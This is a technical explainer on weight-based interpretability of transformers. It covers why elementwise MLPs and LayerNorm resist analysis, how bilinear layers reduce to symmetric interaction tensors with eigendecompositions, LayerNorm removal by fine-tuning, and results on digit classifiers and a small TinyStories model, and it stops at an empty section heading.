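# Replacing hard-to-analyze transformer components: bilinear layers and LayerNorm removal

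## Why MLPs and normalization layers are hard to read from their weights

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current large language models are transformers. A transformer stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the model can inspect its weights, but can rarely tell from them how it reaches a prediction. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies this problem, relies mostly on activations, the intermediate values a model computes as it runs on text. Weight-based analysis, which is more demanding, uses only the weights to explain what a network computes, without running it on data.

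The nonlinear MLP and the normalization layer make a transformer hard to understand from its weights. Researchers have tried replacing the MLP with a simpler layer built from products of pairs of inputs, and removing the normalization layer from trained models.

### The transformer block

The usual description for interpretability purposes comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues' *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The model first looks up a vector for each token, the token's embedding. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every later layer reads from and adds to. A block then makes two additions to it, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write in essence as

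h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and the next block starts from h″.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head scores pairs of positions using a "query" vector from one and a "key" vector from the other. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head uses these weights to take a weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from the other positions.

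The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. In its classic form it computes

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ expands the vector, typically to four times its width, σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry of the result by itself (hence "elementwise"), and W₂ maps the result back to the original width. The entries in the middle are the hidden units, or neurons.

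GPT-style models have a normalization layer before each attention layer, before each MLP and before the unembedding. Each normalization layer rescales its input vector. The unembedding is a large matrix that converts the final residual vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

Most of a transformer's computation consists of additions and matrix multiplications, which compose. If one layer adds its output to the residual stream through a matrix A, and a later layer reads its input through a matrix B, then the product BA gives the strength of the connection between them, even with many layers in between. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. In a model with no blocks, multiplying the unembedding by the embedding gives a table with one entry per pair of tokens. The best such table approximates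 how likely each token is to follow another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Attention heads can be partly analyzed the same way, because a head is a linear map once its attention pattern is given. By expanding products like these, Elhage and colleagues could work out much of the computation in attention-only models with one or two layers.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" studies models without MLPs and describes this omission as a major weakness. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

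### What an elementwise nonlinearity does to the weights

Take a single hidden unit with two inputs and the ReLU function, which returns its argument when that is positive and zero otherwise:

u = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose the unit connects to an output with a weight of 5. If we multiply the weights together, as we would for a linear layer, we get a connection of +5 from x₁ to the output and −5 from x₂.

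At the input (3, 1) this is correct. The unit has the value 2, and raising x₁ by one raises the output by 5. At (1, 3) the difference is −2, so the unit has the value 0, and raising x₁ by one does not change the output. The product of the weights therefore gives the right answer only when x₁ > x₂. How often that holds in practice depends on the inputs the unit receives, and its weights contain no information about those inputs.

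On any one input, a ReLU layer without biases acts as the matrix W₂D(x)W₁, where D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a one for each active unit and a zero for each inactive one. A layer with n hidden units can have up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, each with its own matrix. The inputs that actually occur may produce far fewer patterns, but finding out which ones requires data. A later ReLU layer has its own diagonal matrix, which depends on the first layer's output.

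Smoother functions do not help much. GELU, a rounded version of ReLU common in language models, has no sharp on and off, but its slope still varies with the input. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the difficulty in terms of interactions: an elementwise nonlinearity makes the effect of one input depend on many others at once. A power series shows how. Around zero,

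GELU(z) = z/2 + z²/√(2π) − z⁴/(6√(2π)) + …

If z is a weighted sum of inputs, z² expands into products of two inputs and z⁴ into products of four, and the activation function's power series has infinitely many terms. A table of the effects of single inputs and pairs would therefore omit interactions among larger groups of inputs.

Elhage and colleagues concluded that MLPs, unlike attention, would need to be analyzed neuron by neuron, by working out what each neuron represents and how later layers use it. There is a clear procedure for this when the neurons are interpretable, but in 2021 the team had found few that were.

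### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

The normalization layer looks like a much smaller matter. It has few parameters and a short formula. For a vector x with H entries, LayerNorm is

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ is the mean of the H entries, σ is their standard deviation, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. (This σ is a number, unrelated to the nonlinear function in the MLP formula; both uses are standard.) The gain γ and the bias β are learned vectors. Implementations also add a tiny constant under the square root in σ, to avoid dividing by zero.

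RMSNorm leaves out the mean and the bias:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_H²)/H)

Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed RMSNorm in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, on the hypothesis that subtracting the mean contributes little to LayerNorm's success. RMSNorm performed comparably to LayerNorm across several kinds of network and reduced running time by 7 to 64 percent. The two formulas give the same result, apart from the bias, when the entries of x already average zero.

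Most of what LayerNorm does is linear, and an analyst can fold it into the neighbouring weights. Suppose the next layer multiplies by a matrix W and adds a bias b. Subtracting the mean is itself multiplication by a fixed matrix, C = I − (1/H)11ᵀ, where 1 is the vector of all ones. Multiplying by the gain is multiplication by a diagonal matrix. Putting the pieces together,

W·LayerNorm(x) + b = (1/σ) · [W diag(γ) C] x + [Wβ + b]

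Both square brackets are constants. One computes them once, treats them as the layer's real weight and bias, and forgets about γ and β.

The centring can also be moved into the layers that write to the stream. In *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) subtract each column's mean from that column in those layers' matrices. The layers' output then always averages zero, so RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm without changing the model's predictions. This requires every branch that feeds the normalization layer to end in a linear layer or something else that guarantees a zero mean, and many widely used architectures meet this condition. The goal was to speed up inference, which improved by 2 to 12 percent, but the result also matters for interpretability because it means that findings about the difficulty that remains in LayerNorm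 after centring is moved out apply to RMSNorm as well.

That difficulty comes from the factor 1/σ, which differs from token to token and depends on every entry of the vector. Doubling x doubles σ and so leaves the output unchanged, which no linear map other than zero would do. For example, RMSNorm with a gain of one maps (3, 1), whose root mean square is about 2.24, to (1.34, 0.45). If another component of the model adds 6 to the second entry only, the vector becomes (3, 7), whose root mean square is about 5.39, and the output is (0.56, 1.30). The first output entry falls by more than half even though the first input entry did not change.

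*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) lists three ways normalization makes a model harder to analyze. Because of the final normalization layer, a direction in the residual stream does not correspond to a fixed change in the logits. The intermediate normalization layers prevent an exact split of the network into separate paths. It was also unclear whether normalization performed part of the model's computation, as it did in toy models that Heimersheim cites from Winsor's *Re-examining LayerNorm* (2022), where it was the only nonlinearity.

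Elhage and colleagues are somewhat less concerned about the second point. The scale is one number per token, so it multiplies every path through that normalization layer equally, and one can treat it as a variable reweighting of those paths. But paths through different normalization layers are multiplied by different unknown factors, so there is no simple way to say which path matters more. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) add in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that each component affects almost every later component through the scale, so a graph of which components influence which has nearly every possible connection.

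Batch normalization, an older technique common in image networks, avoids these problems. It also subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, but it computes these across a batch of examples during training and uses fixed estimates afterwards. The operation is then "simply a linear transform", as Ioffe and Szegedy wrote in *Batch Normalization* (2015), and it folds completely into the neighbouring layers. Elhage and colleagues suggested training transformers with it for this reason, but it performs worse than LayerNorm in language models. Baroni and colleagues attribute this to differences between the statistics in training and those at inference.

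### Working around the two components

Most researchers leave the model as it is and study its MLPs, and its activations generally, mainly with tools from sparse dictionary learning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to express a model's activations as sums of a few directions, called features, from a large learned collection. A transcoder is a similar sparse network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, and so serves as a substitute for the layer.

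Pearce and colleagues object that these methods show which features are present but not how the MLP's weights construct them. Estimates of how features interact, based on gradients or linear approximations, have weak guarantees of holding on other data. A transcoder does better here than an SAE because it at least connects inputs to outputs. But its weights are not the original layer's weights, and they match that layer only to the extent that the transcoder's fit on the training text generalizes.

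The workaround for normalization is cruder and treats σ as a constant. An analyst can fix σ at the value recorded for each token while the model processes a particular text, or at an average over many texts. Baroni and colleagues describe this as the most common approach. Barez and colleagues still rely on it in November 2026, omitting normalization from their equations because, they argue, for a fixed input it is close to an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) with a rescaling. This is reasonable for questions about that one input, but not for predicting what would happen if some component were absent, because removing the component changes σ and the fixed value does not reflect that change.

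### Changing the model

The alternative is to build or alter a model so that the awkward component is gone, and there are two routes.

One approach is to train with a different component from the start. Many current models, including Llama 3, already use an MLP variant called SwiGLU. It is a gated linear unit (GLU), which multiplies two linear projections of the input after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. In SwiGLU, that function is Swish, which resembles a smooth version of ReLU. Pearce and colleagues study the version without this function, called a bilinear layer, in which each hidden unit is the product of two linear projections.

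The other route starts from a trained model and removes the component during a short period of further training, called fine-tuning. Heimersheim did this with GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019, by replacing the per-token σ in every LayerNorm with a fixed number. Baroni and colleagues extended the method to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The first version of their paper had a title about transformers in general, and its abstract claimed that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The version for the ICLR 2026 conference is titled *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, and its abstract makes a narrower claim about these models.

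With the first route, researchers end up understanding a new model trained for the purpose. The second gives them a model that is similar, but not identical, to one people already study. Heimersheim says it is unknown whether insights from the altered model would transfer to the original, and argues that understanding any capable language model would be valuable.

### Measuring what a replacement costs

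Replacing a component is of little use if it makes the model's predictions much worse. The standard measure of prediction quality is cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. At each position, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is averaged over many tokens and expressed in units called nats. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 5 percent would have a loss of about 3.0 nats.

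Small differences in loss are easier to judge when converted to perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 3.0 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, roughly the uncertainty of an even choice among 20 tokens. Adding 0.05 nats to any starting loss multiplies perplexity by e^0.05, an increase of about 5 percent. Other small differences convert the same way, so adding 0.01 nats raises perplexity by about 1 percent.

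Extra training changes a model's loss even when its architecture stays the same, so comparing a model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm with the original would mix the effect of removing LayerNorm with the effect of extra training. A better baseline is a vanilla fine-tuned control, which is the same model fine-tuned for the same number of steps with LayerNorm kept. On The Pile, a large and varied collection of text, Heimersheim's best model without LayerNorm had a loss of 2.900 (perplexity 18.2), compared with 2.850 (perplexity 17.3) for such a control.

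Whether a 0.05-nat increase in loss matters depends on what the model is for. Using published scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training compute, Heimersheim estimates that the increase is equivalent to shrinking a model from 117 million parameters to 93 million. That is acceptable for a model used only in research. For a production model it is significant by current standards, and Heimersheim would not expect a developer to accept it.

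## How a bilinear layer becomes a table of pairwise interactions

A gated linear unit has three weight matrices:

GLU(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx))

W and V both project the input x up to the hidden width, and P projects the product back down to the width of the residual stream. A bilinear layer leaves out the nonlinear function σ:

y = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

A bilinear layer is still nonlinear because it multiplies the input by itself, so doubling the input x quadruples the output y. But the nonlinearity is simple enough that a table can describe everything the layer does, with one number for each combination of an output and a pair of inputs.

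Sharkey (2023) first proposed using such layers for interpretability in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, aiming to extend Elhage and colleagues' analysis of attention-only transformers to models that also have MLPs. The note contains algebra and no experiments. In the workshop paper *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) showed how to break the table into simpler parts and tried this on trained networks. They then expanded it with Sharkey and José Oramas into a longer paper, *Bilinear MLPs*.

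### From one hidden unit to a tensor

Each hidden unit has one row of W, call it w, and one row of V, call it v. Its value is the product of two weighted sums, (w·x)(v·x). With two inputs this multiplies out to

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂) = w₁v₁x₁² + w₁v₂x₁x₂ + w₂v₁x₂x₁ + w₂v₂x₂²

The coefficients form a 2 × 2 matrix with wᵢvⱼ in row i and column j. This matrix is wvᵀ, and the unit's value is xᵀ(wvᵀ)x. The same formula holds for any number of inputs. Unlike the power series for GELU, it has no products of more than two inputs.

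Stacking the matrices of all the hidden units gives a three-dimensional array of numbers, or third-order tensor. Hidden units matter only through the outputs they feed, so it is convenient to multiply in the output projection as well:

Bₖᵢⱼ = Σₐ Pₖₐ Wₐᵢ Vₐⱼ

where a runs over the hidden units. Output k is then

yₖ = Σᵢⱼ Bₖᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

These numbers describe the layer completely, for every possible input, and computing them takes no data.

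The table still contains some redundancy. Since x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same number, entries (1, 2) and (2, 1) of an output's matrix matter only through their sum. Any square matrix M splits into two parts:

M = ½(M + Mᵀ) + ½(M − Mᵀ)

The second part, A, is antisymmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. Because xᵀAx is a single number, it equals its own transpose, xᵀAᵀx, which is −xᵀAx. Only zero equals its own negative, so dropping A doesn't change the output. The remaining part is symmetric, with each pair's weight divided evenly between its two entries.

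Symmetrizing also lets us check whether two bilinear layers compute the same function. They do exactly when their symmetrized tensors match, as Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* Comparing the weight matrices directly is unreliable because different weights can give the same function. Swapping W and V, reordering the hidden units, or doubling a row of W and halving the matching row of V changes the weights but not the layer's function or its symmetrized tensor. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that ordinary networks do not appear to allow any comparison that is at once independent of data, unaffected by such changes to the weights and practical to compute.

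The pairs need not be pairs of single coordinates. Suppose the input is a mixture of two feature directions, x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂, and M is the symmetric matrix for some output. Then

xᵀMx = a₁² d₁ᵀMd₁ + 2a₁a₂ d₁ᵀMd₂ + a₂² d₂ᵀMd₂

For an input with two features, a bilinear layer's output has one term for each feature and one for the pair. Adding features adds more pairs, but no term involves more than two features. Sharkey contrasts this with a ReLU layer, which has to be computed before we know which units are active. In a bilinear layer, each unit is multiplied by another linear projection of the input.

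Sharkey applies the same expansion to the parts of a transformer. In a model with one block, the vector that enters the MLP is the sum of the token's embedding and the output of each attention head. Substituting this sum into the layer gives one term for the embedding with itself, one for each head with the embedding, and one for each pair of heads, including each head with itself. A model with 12 heads has 91 terms, which can be studied separately. The expansion takes the attention patterns as given and leaves out normalization, and Sharkey does not extend it beyond one block.

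### One output direction at a time

Most questions about a layer concern one direction in its output, such as the direction that raises the logit of a particular token. Call this direction u. Adding up the outputs' matrices with the entries of u as weights gives a single symmetric matrix, the interaction matrix:

Q = Σₖ uₖBₖ, so that u·y = xᵀQx

Q still has an entry for every pair of inputs, which at a width of 512 means about 131,000 distinct numbers. A change of coordinates makes it much simpler. An eigenvector of Q is a direction that Q stretches or flips without turning, and its eigenvalue λ is the factor by which it does so. The spectral theorem guarantees that a symmetric matrix has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to each other, with real eigenvalues. If e₁, e₂ and so on are those eigenvectors, scaled to length one, then

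u·y = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

The layer's output in direction u is now exactly a sum with one term per eigenvector and no cross terms. Each term is the eigenvalue times the square of the input's component along that eigenvector. Terms with positive eigenvalues can only raise the output, and those with negative eigenvalues can only lower it.

The smallest useful example has one hidden unit and two inputs, with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The unit computes x₁x₂. Its matrix wvᵀ has a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere, and symmetrizing gives

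Q = [0, ½; ½, 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue +½, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½. The formula above becomes

x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4

On inputs that are either 0 or 1, this is an AND gate:

| x₁ | x₂ | (x₁ + x₂)²/4 | (x₁ − x₂)²/4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | ¼ | ¼ | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | ¼ | ¼ | 0 |
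| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When only one of the two inputs is on, it activates both eigenvectors equally, and their contributions cancel. When both inputs are on, they activate only the positive eigenvector. Pearce and colleagues found a negation circuit in a small language model that works in much the same way.

The example also shows why it is better to study the symmetrized table than the weights. A layer with two hidden units could compute the same gate with w = v = (½, ½) in one unit, w = v = (½, −½) in the other, and output weights of +1 and −1. Its weight matrices are very different from those of the one-unit version, but Q is the same.

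Eigenvalues typically come in pairs of opposite sign. The symmetrized matrix for a single hidden unit has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, (w·v + |w||v|)/2 and (w·v − |w||v|)/2, where |w| is the length of w. The first is never negative and the second is never positive. Unless w and v lie along the same line, both are nonzero, so the unit contributes one term that raises the output and one that lowers it.

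### Biases

Without biases, a bilinear layer gives the same output for x as for −x. The AND gate above, for instance, also returns 1 at (−1, −1). Such a layer cannot compute a plain linear function. Adding a bias to each projection removes the restriction:

(Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c) = Wx ⊙ Vx + (c ⊙ Wx + b ⊙ Vx) + b ⊙ c

Biases in a bilinear layer add linear terms as well as a constant, whereas in an ordinary linear layer they add only a constant. For example, with w = (−1, 0), v = (0, −1) and both biases equal to 1, a single unit computes (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) = 1 − x₁ − x₂ + x₁x₂. On 0/1 inputs this is a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0.

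To put a layer with biases in the same form as one without them, one adds a constant 1 to the input vector and attaches b to W and c to V as an extra column. (The ICLR paper by Pearce and colleagues, who write the biases as b₁ and b₂, has a misprint here. It gives the enlarged W as [W; b₂] instead of [W; b₁], which would give both projections the same bias.) The table gains one row and one column. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) describe how to read the enlarged table. Diagonal entries multiply an input by itself, off-diagonal entries let one input gate another, and entries in the constant's row and column are linear terms. The entry where that row and column meet is the constant term.

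How much biases matter in practice seems to depend on the network. Pearce and colleagues left them out of most of their models without harm. The exception was an image classifier that had to compare a similarity score with a threshold. They add that training often settles on a quadratic substitute even when it could use biases. By contrast, Dooms and colleagues studied a network of three bilinear layers that classifies photographed house-number digits, and found that interactions with the constant made up about 90 percent of the norm of the tables in the first two layers, so those layers were close to linear. Without a constant input, three stacked bilinear layers can only produce products of exactly eight inputs, which is a bad fit for most problems. A transformer probably has less need of biases to avoid this, since its residual stream carries the original vector past each layer.

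### With and without known features

What one does with the table depends on which meaningful directions are already known. Pearce and colleagues distinguish three situations.

If features are available for both the input and the output of the layer, for example from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on each, the table can be rewritten in terms of features. For two input features f and g and an output feature with interaction matrix Q, fᵀQg measures how strongly f and g together affect that output. If the output feature comes from an SAE, the right direction u is the one the encoder uses to compute the feature's activation. The full list of pairs is long, but few matter at any one token. In Pearce and colleagues' smallest language model, the SAEs have 2,048 features, which form about 2.1 million pairs, but only 30 features are active at a time, which form 465.

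This is the most direct use of the table, and it also depends most on data, because the features come from activations. A table of feature pairs also leaves out some interactions. An SAE does not reconstruct its input perfectly, and the part it misses still passes through the layer and interacts with the rest of the input.

If only the output directions are known, the eigendecomposition gives the input directions. In a single-layer network, the output direction u can be a row of the unembedding, but the difference between two rows is often a better choice because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. In deeper models, u usually has to come from an SAE. Repeating the procedure for enough output directions recovers the whole tensor, using the pseudo-inverse to avoid counting similar directions twice. Eigenvectors for different outputs can overlap, unlike those for a single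 output.

Ideally, a few eigenvalues are large and the rest are negligible. Keeping the k eigenvalues of largest magnitude gives the best rank-k approximation to Q, and the error in the output is at most the magnitude of the largest discarded eigenvalue times the squared length of x. RMSNorm with its gain folded away fixes that squared length at the number of entries in the vector, so a single bound covers every token. Pearce and colleagues cite the possibility of proving such bounds as a reason to prefer weight-based analysis. However, the bound describes the worst case, and the eigenvalues don't depend on which inputs actually occur. An eigenvector with a large eigenvalue contributes nothing if real inputs have no component along it. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues instead ranked some eigenvectors by their average activation, which requires running the model on data.

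If no features are known, one can look for the output directions that account for most of the tensor. Sharkey suggested higher-order singular value decomposition (HOSVD) for this. Pearce and colleagues use a simple version, in which they flatten each output's matrix into one long row, so that the tensor becomes a matrix with one row per output, and then apply the standard singular value decomposition. The result is a ranked list of output directions, each with its own interaction matrix, which one can break into eigenvectors as before. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the top direction separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal one (mainly 5). The second direction sorted digits by the slant of their top stroke. Pearce and colleagues did not find these directions much easier to interpret than the ten digits themselves, and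 they expect the method to be more useful when a model has many outputs.

### The size of the table

The full tensor is much bigger than the weights it comes from. Pearce and colleagues' smallest language model has a width of 512 and a hidden size of 2,048, which gives the following counts for each layer:

| Object | Numbers to store |
|---|---|
| W, V and P together | 3,145,728 |
| Tensor with one matrix per hidden unit | 536,870,912 |
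| Tensor with P multiplied in | 134,217,728 |
| The same, counting symmetric entries once | 67,239,936 |
| Interaction matrix for one output direction | 262,144 |

After symmetrization, the table has about 21 times as many distinct entries as the layer has weights, so the weights cannot produce every possible table. Dooms and colleagues note that a bilinear layer is less expressive than a general map built from pairs of inputs.

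In practice, one rarely needs to build the tensor. Multiplying u by Pᵀ gives one coefficient per hidden unit, and summing the matrices wvᵀ weighted by these coefficients, then symmetrizing, gives Q directly. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, calculates that in a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 8B, whose width is 4,096, an interaction matrix has about 17 million entries and the full tensor about 69 billion per layer. The survey treats a tensor of this size as a requirement of HOSVD, but the output directions can be found without it. They depend only on how similar the outputs' matrices are to one another, which can be computed from dot products between rows of W and V. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use a similar shortcut to compare whole networks without building their tensors.

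### What eigenvectors can miss

The eigendecomposition is exact, but that does not make its parts meaningful. One obstacle is that the eigenvectors of a given output are always at right angles to each other, whether or not the features the network uses are. Suppose an output really is the sum of two squared features, (f·x)² + (g·x)², with f = (1, 0) and g = (0.6, 0.8). These directions are about 53 degrees apart. The interaction matrix is

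Q = [1.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64]

and its eigenvectors are (2, 1)/√5, with eigenvalue 1.6, and (1, −2)/√5, with eigenvalue 0.4. One is a blend of f and g, and the other is proportional to their difference. Neither is a feature. Nor could a cleverer method recover f and g from Q alone, because both descriptions give exactly the same matrix. When two eigenvalues are equal, even the eigenvectors are no longer unique.

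This problem is probably common in language models. Many researchers believe that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. But a layer of width 512 has at most 512 eigenvectors per output, all perpendicular. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues expect some features to be split across several eigenvectors, and some eigenvectors to make sense only in combination with others.

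Perpendicular eigenvectors are an advantage if the parts of a task are also perpendicular. In *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue this for arithmetic and similar problems. They analyze an idealized form of training in which the loss is the squared distance between Q and a known target matrix. If Q lines up with the target's perpendicular components, each component grows or shrinks independently, so one could delete one ability without disturbing the rest. However, they assume this alignment, and training on text involves no such target matrix.

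Other decompositions do not require orthogonal directions. One of them, the canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition, writes a tensor as a sum of terms, each the outer product of three vectors. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* recommends it when the vectors should be interpretable, because the decomposition is unique under certain conditions. The standard condition guarantees uniqueness for at most 767 terms when the tensor has width 512, but a layer with 2,048 hidden units may need far more. Pearce and colleagues suggest applying sparse dictionary learning to the tensor, which would also allow non-orthogonal directions.

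A single eigenvector may also represent several patterns. Its term squares e·x, so inputs pointing along e and opposite to e have the same effect. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues found eigenvectors for the digit 1 whose positive and negative parts matched strokes at different slants. They also describe a hypothetical set of images in which each digit fills only one quarter of the picture. Patterns in different quarters would never occur together, so one eigenvector could contain four unrelated patterns without interference. They expect the same in language models, where only a small fraction of the possible tokens appear in any one context.

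## What the decomposition finds in image classifiers and small language models

The algebra holds for any bilinear layer, trained or not. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces tables with a few large eigenvalues, and whether people can interpret the matching eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues, who presented their main results at the ICLR conference in 2025, first studied image classifiers, where they could display an eigenvector as a picture, and then language models with up to 335 million parameters.

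### Digits and clothing

MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains the same number of images of clothing in ten classes. Pearce and colleagues trained a classifier on each dataset with three parts: an embedding matrix that turns the pixels into a vector, one bilinear layer without biases, and an unembedding matrix that turns the result into one logit per class. They used each class's row of the unembedding matrix as an output direction, so the eigenvectors can be computed from the weights alone.

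Mapping an eigenvector back through the embedding gives a picture with positive and negative pixels. An input image produces a large term if it overlaps strongly with either the positive or the negative pixels, but a term close to zero if it overlaps equally with both, because the positive and negative contributions cancel before squaring.

Each digit has 512 eigenvalues, but only a few are far from zero. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors match the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two match the bottom part of the digit. The negative eigenvectors are less intuitive, but they mostly match strokes that a 5 should not have, such as an upward curve in the top right. In Fashion-MNIST, the top eigenvectors detect edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

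Reading one eigenvector alone can be misleading. In the workshop paper, the three images with the highest activation on the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector for 1 responds to horizontal lines across the middle, which 4s have, so Pearce and colleagues expect the two terms to cancel. The ICLR paper describes a similar case, in which a badly drawn 5 activated the positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 about equally. The model still classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors lowered the logit for 5 far less than they lowered the others.

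Most eigenvectors hardly affect accuracy. In the workshop model, which had a width of 300, keeping only the 10 largest eigenvalues per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1 percent. In the ICLR version, Pearce and colleagues report that keeping only a handful reduced it by about 0.01 percent.

The top eigenvectors are also similar across training runs. Over five runs at each model size, their cosine similarity was between 0.8 and 0.9, and generally higher in larger models. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in the 784 pixels of an MNIST image typically have a similarity of a few hundredths.) The similarity was lower between models of very different sizes. The best matches between models of width 30 and width 300 had similarities of 0.5 to 0.6, though eigenvectors that match this well can still look alike as images.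 These comparisons take one eigenvector at a time, whereas the tensor similarity of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compares whole networks.

Overfitting is visible in the same pictures. Without regularization, the eigenvectors had large values on pixels near the edge of the image, which are rarely on. These values disappeared when Pearce and colleagues added random noise to the training images. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not help even at high settings, and shifting the images by up to seven pixels only smoothed the patches out. In the workshop paper, noise at every layer raised validation accuracy from 98.05 to 98.34 percent, which is consistent with the edge values being harmful. According to the main text of the ICLR paper, more noise leaves fewer important eigenvalues, but the measurements in its appendix show that noise leaves more of them and weight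 decay (a penalty on large weights) leaves fewer.

Pearce and colleagues also decomposed a digit classifier with two bilinear layers by treating each second-layer eigenvector as an output direction for the first layer. Each digit typically had one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue in the second layer. For the digit 6, the positive term traced back to sharp strokes specific to a 6, and the negative term traced back partly to vague 6-like shapes. Pearce and colleagues hypothesize that the negative term penalizes images that only roughly resemble a 6.

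### Recovering a hidden labelling rule

Pictures of strokes are easy to over-interpret because nobody knows in advance what the network should contain, so a task with a known answer is a firmer test. In 2023, Stephen Casper challenged researchers to find the rule behind an MNIST classifier that answered only "true" or "false". According to Pearce and colleagues, the answer was "true" if the image closely resembled one particular picture of a 1, or the same picture with light and dark reversed. Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn had found the rule by combining several methods, with access to the dataset and a hint about what to look for.

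Casper's network is not bilinear, so the eigendecomposition does not work on it. Pearce and colleagues therefore trained their own bilinear model on the same task and did not solve the original network. They decomposed the difference between the "true" and "false" logits and found one large positive eigenvalue, with the rest at or close to zero. The eigenvector for that large eigenvalue was enough to do the task. Images close to the target match its positive pixels, and images close to the reversed target match its negative ones. Two minor eigenvectors seemed to fit quirks of the training data and vanished with stronger regularization.

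Pearce and colleagues knew the rule before they applied the decomposition, and the task suits the method unusually well. A rule that treats an image and its negative alike is close to a single squared projection, because squaring removes the sign. A rule with many exceptions, or one that depends on three strokes together, would not fit into one eigenvector. Still, the decomposition showed the rule without using any images, whereas the earlier solution needed them.

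### Changing predictions with masks built from weights

If the eigenvectors describe what a classifier responds to, a pattern built from them should be able to change its answers. Eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so adding one to an image would activate several at once. To avoid this, Pearce and colleagues took the top 10 positive eigenvectors and used the pseudo-inverse to compute a mask for each, which has a dot product of 1 with its own eigenvector and 0 with the others. For two overlapping directions, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the mask for the first would be (1, −0.75).

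In a model trained with noise, adding the masks for the digit 3 to test images lowered accuracy clearly more than adding the same masks with their pixels shuffled. The model also mistook other digits for a 3 more often, though the masks do not look like a 3. In a model trained without noise, Pearce and colleagues could restrict the mask to edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1 percent of images, exploiting the overfitting they had seen in the eigenvectors.

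Computing the masks required no training and no runs of the model. Unlike the pictures, the experiment is causal, because it tests a prediction derived from the weights by changing the input and measuring the effect.

### Language without an autoencoder

Eigenvectors are harder to interpret in a language model than in an image classifier, because a person can't look at the residual stream the way they can look at an image. The easiest case is a model with one block, where the unembedding still provides the output directions. For the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues trained such a model, with 22 million parameters and no normalization or biases, on TinyStories, a collection of about two million short, simple stories.

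In this model, some interactions between tokens can be read directly from the weights. For example, an attention head can pass on an earlier token A, which combines with the current token B to predict a token C. When C was a quotation mark, 99 of the 100 largest weights for one head had a verb such as "say", "shout" or "whisper" as A and a comma or colon as B. Finding this pattern required no text beyond that used to train the model, but these weights don't measure how strongly the head attends to the verb.

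The eigenvectors took more interpretation, and Pearce and colleagues had to look at the passages that activated each one most. For the output "swim", the first attempt found mostly grammatical patterns that would fit any verb, so they subtracted the average unembedding of nine other verbs. One positive eigenvector then responded to aquatic animals as the subject, and one negative eigenvector to water that people don't swim in, such as rain, puddles and baths. The top positive eigenvector was active both after "love to", where a verb fits, and in passages about putting on clothes, where "swim" could begin "swimsuit".

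### The negation circuit

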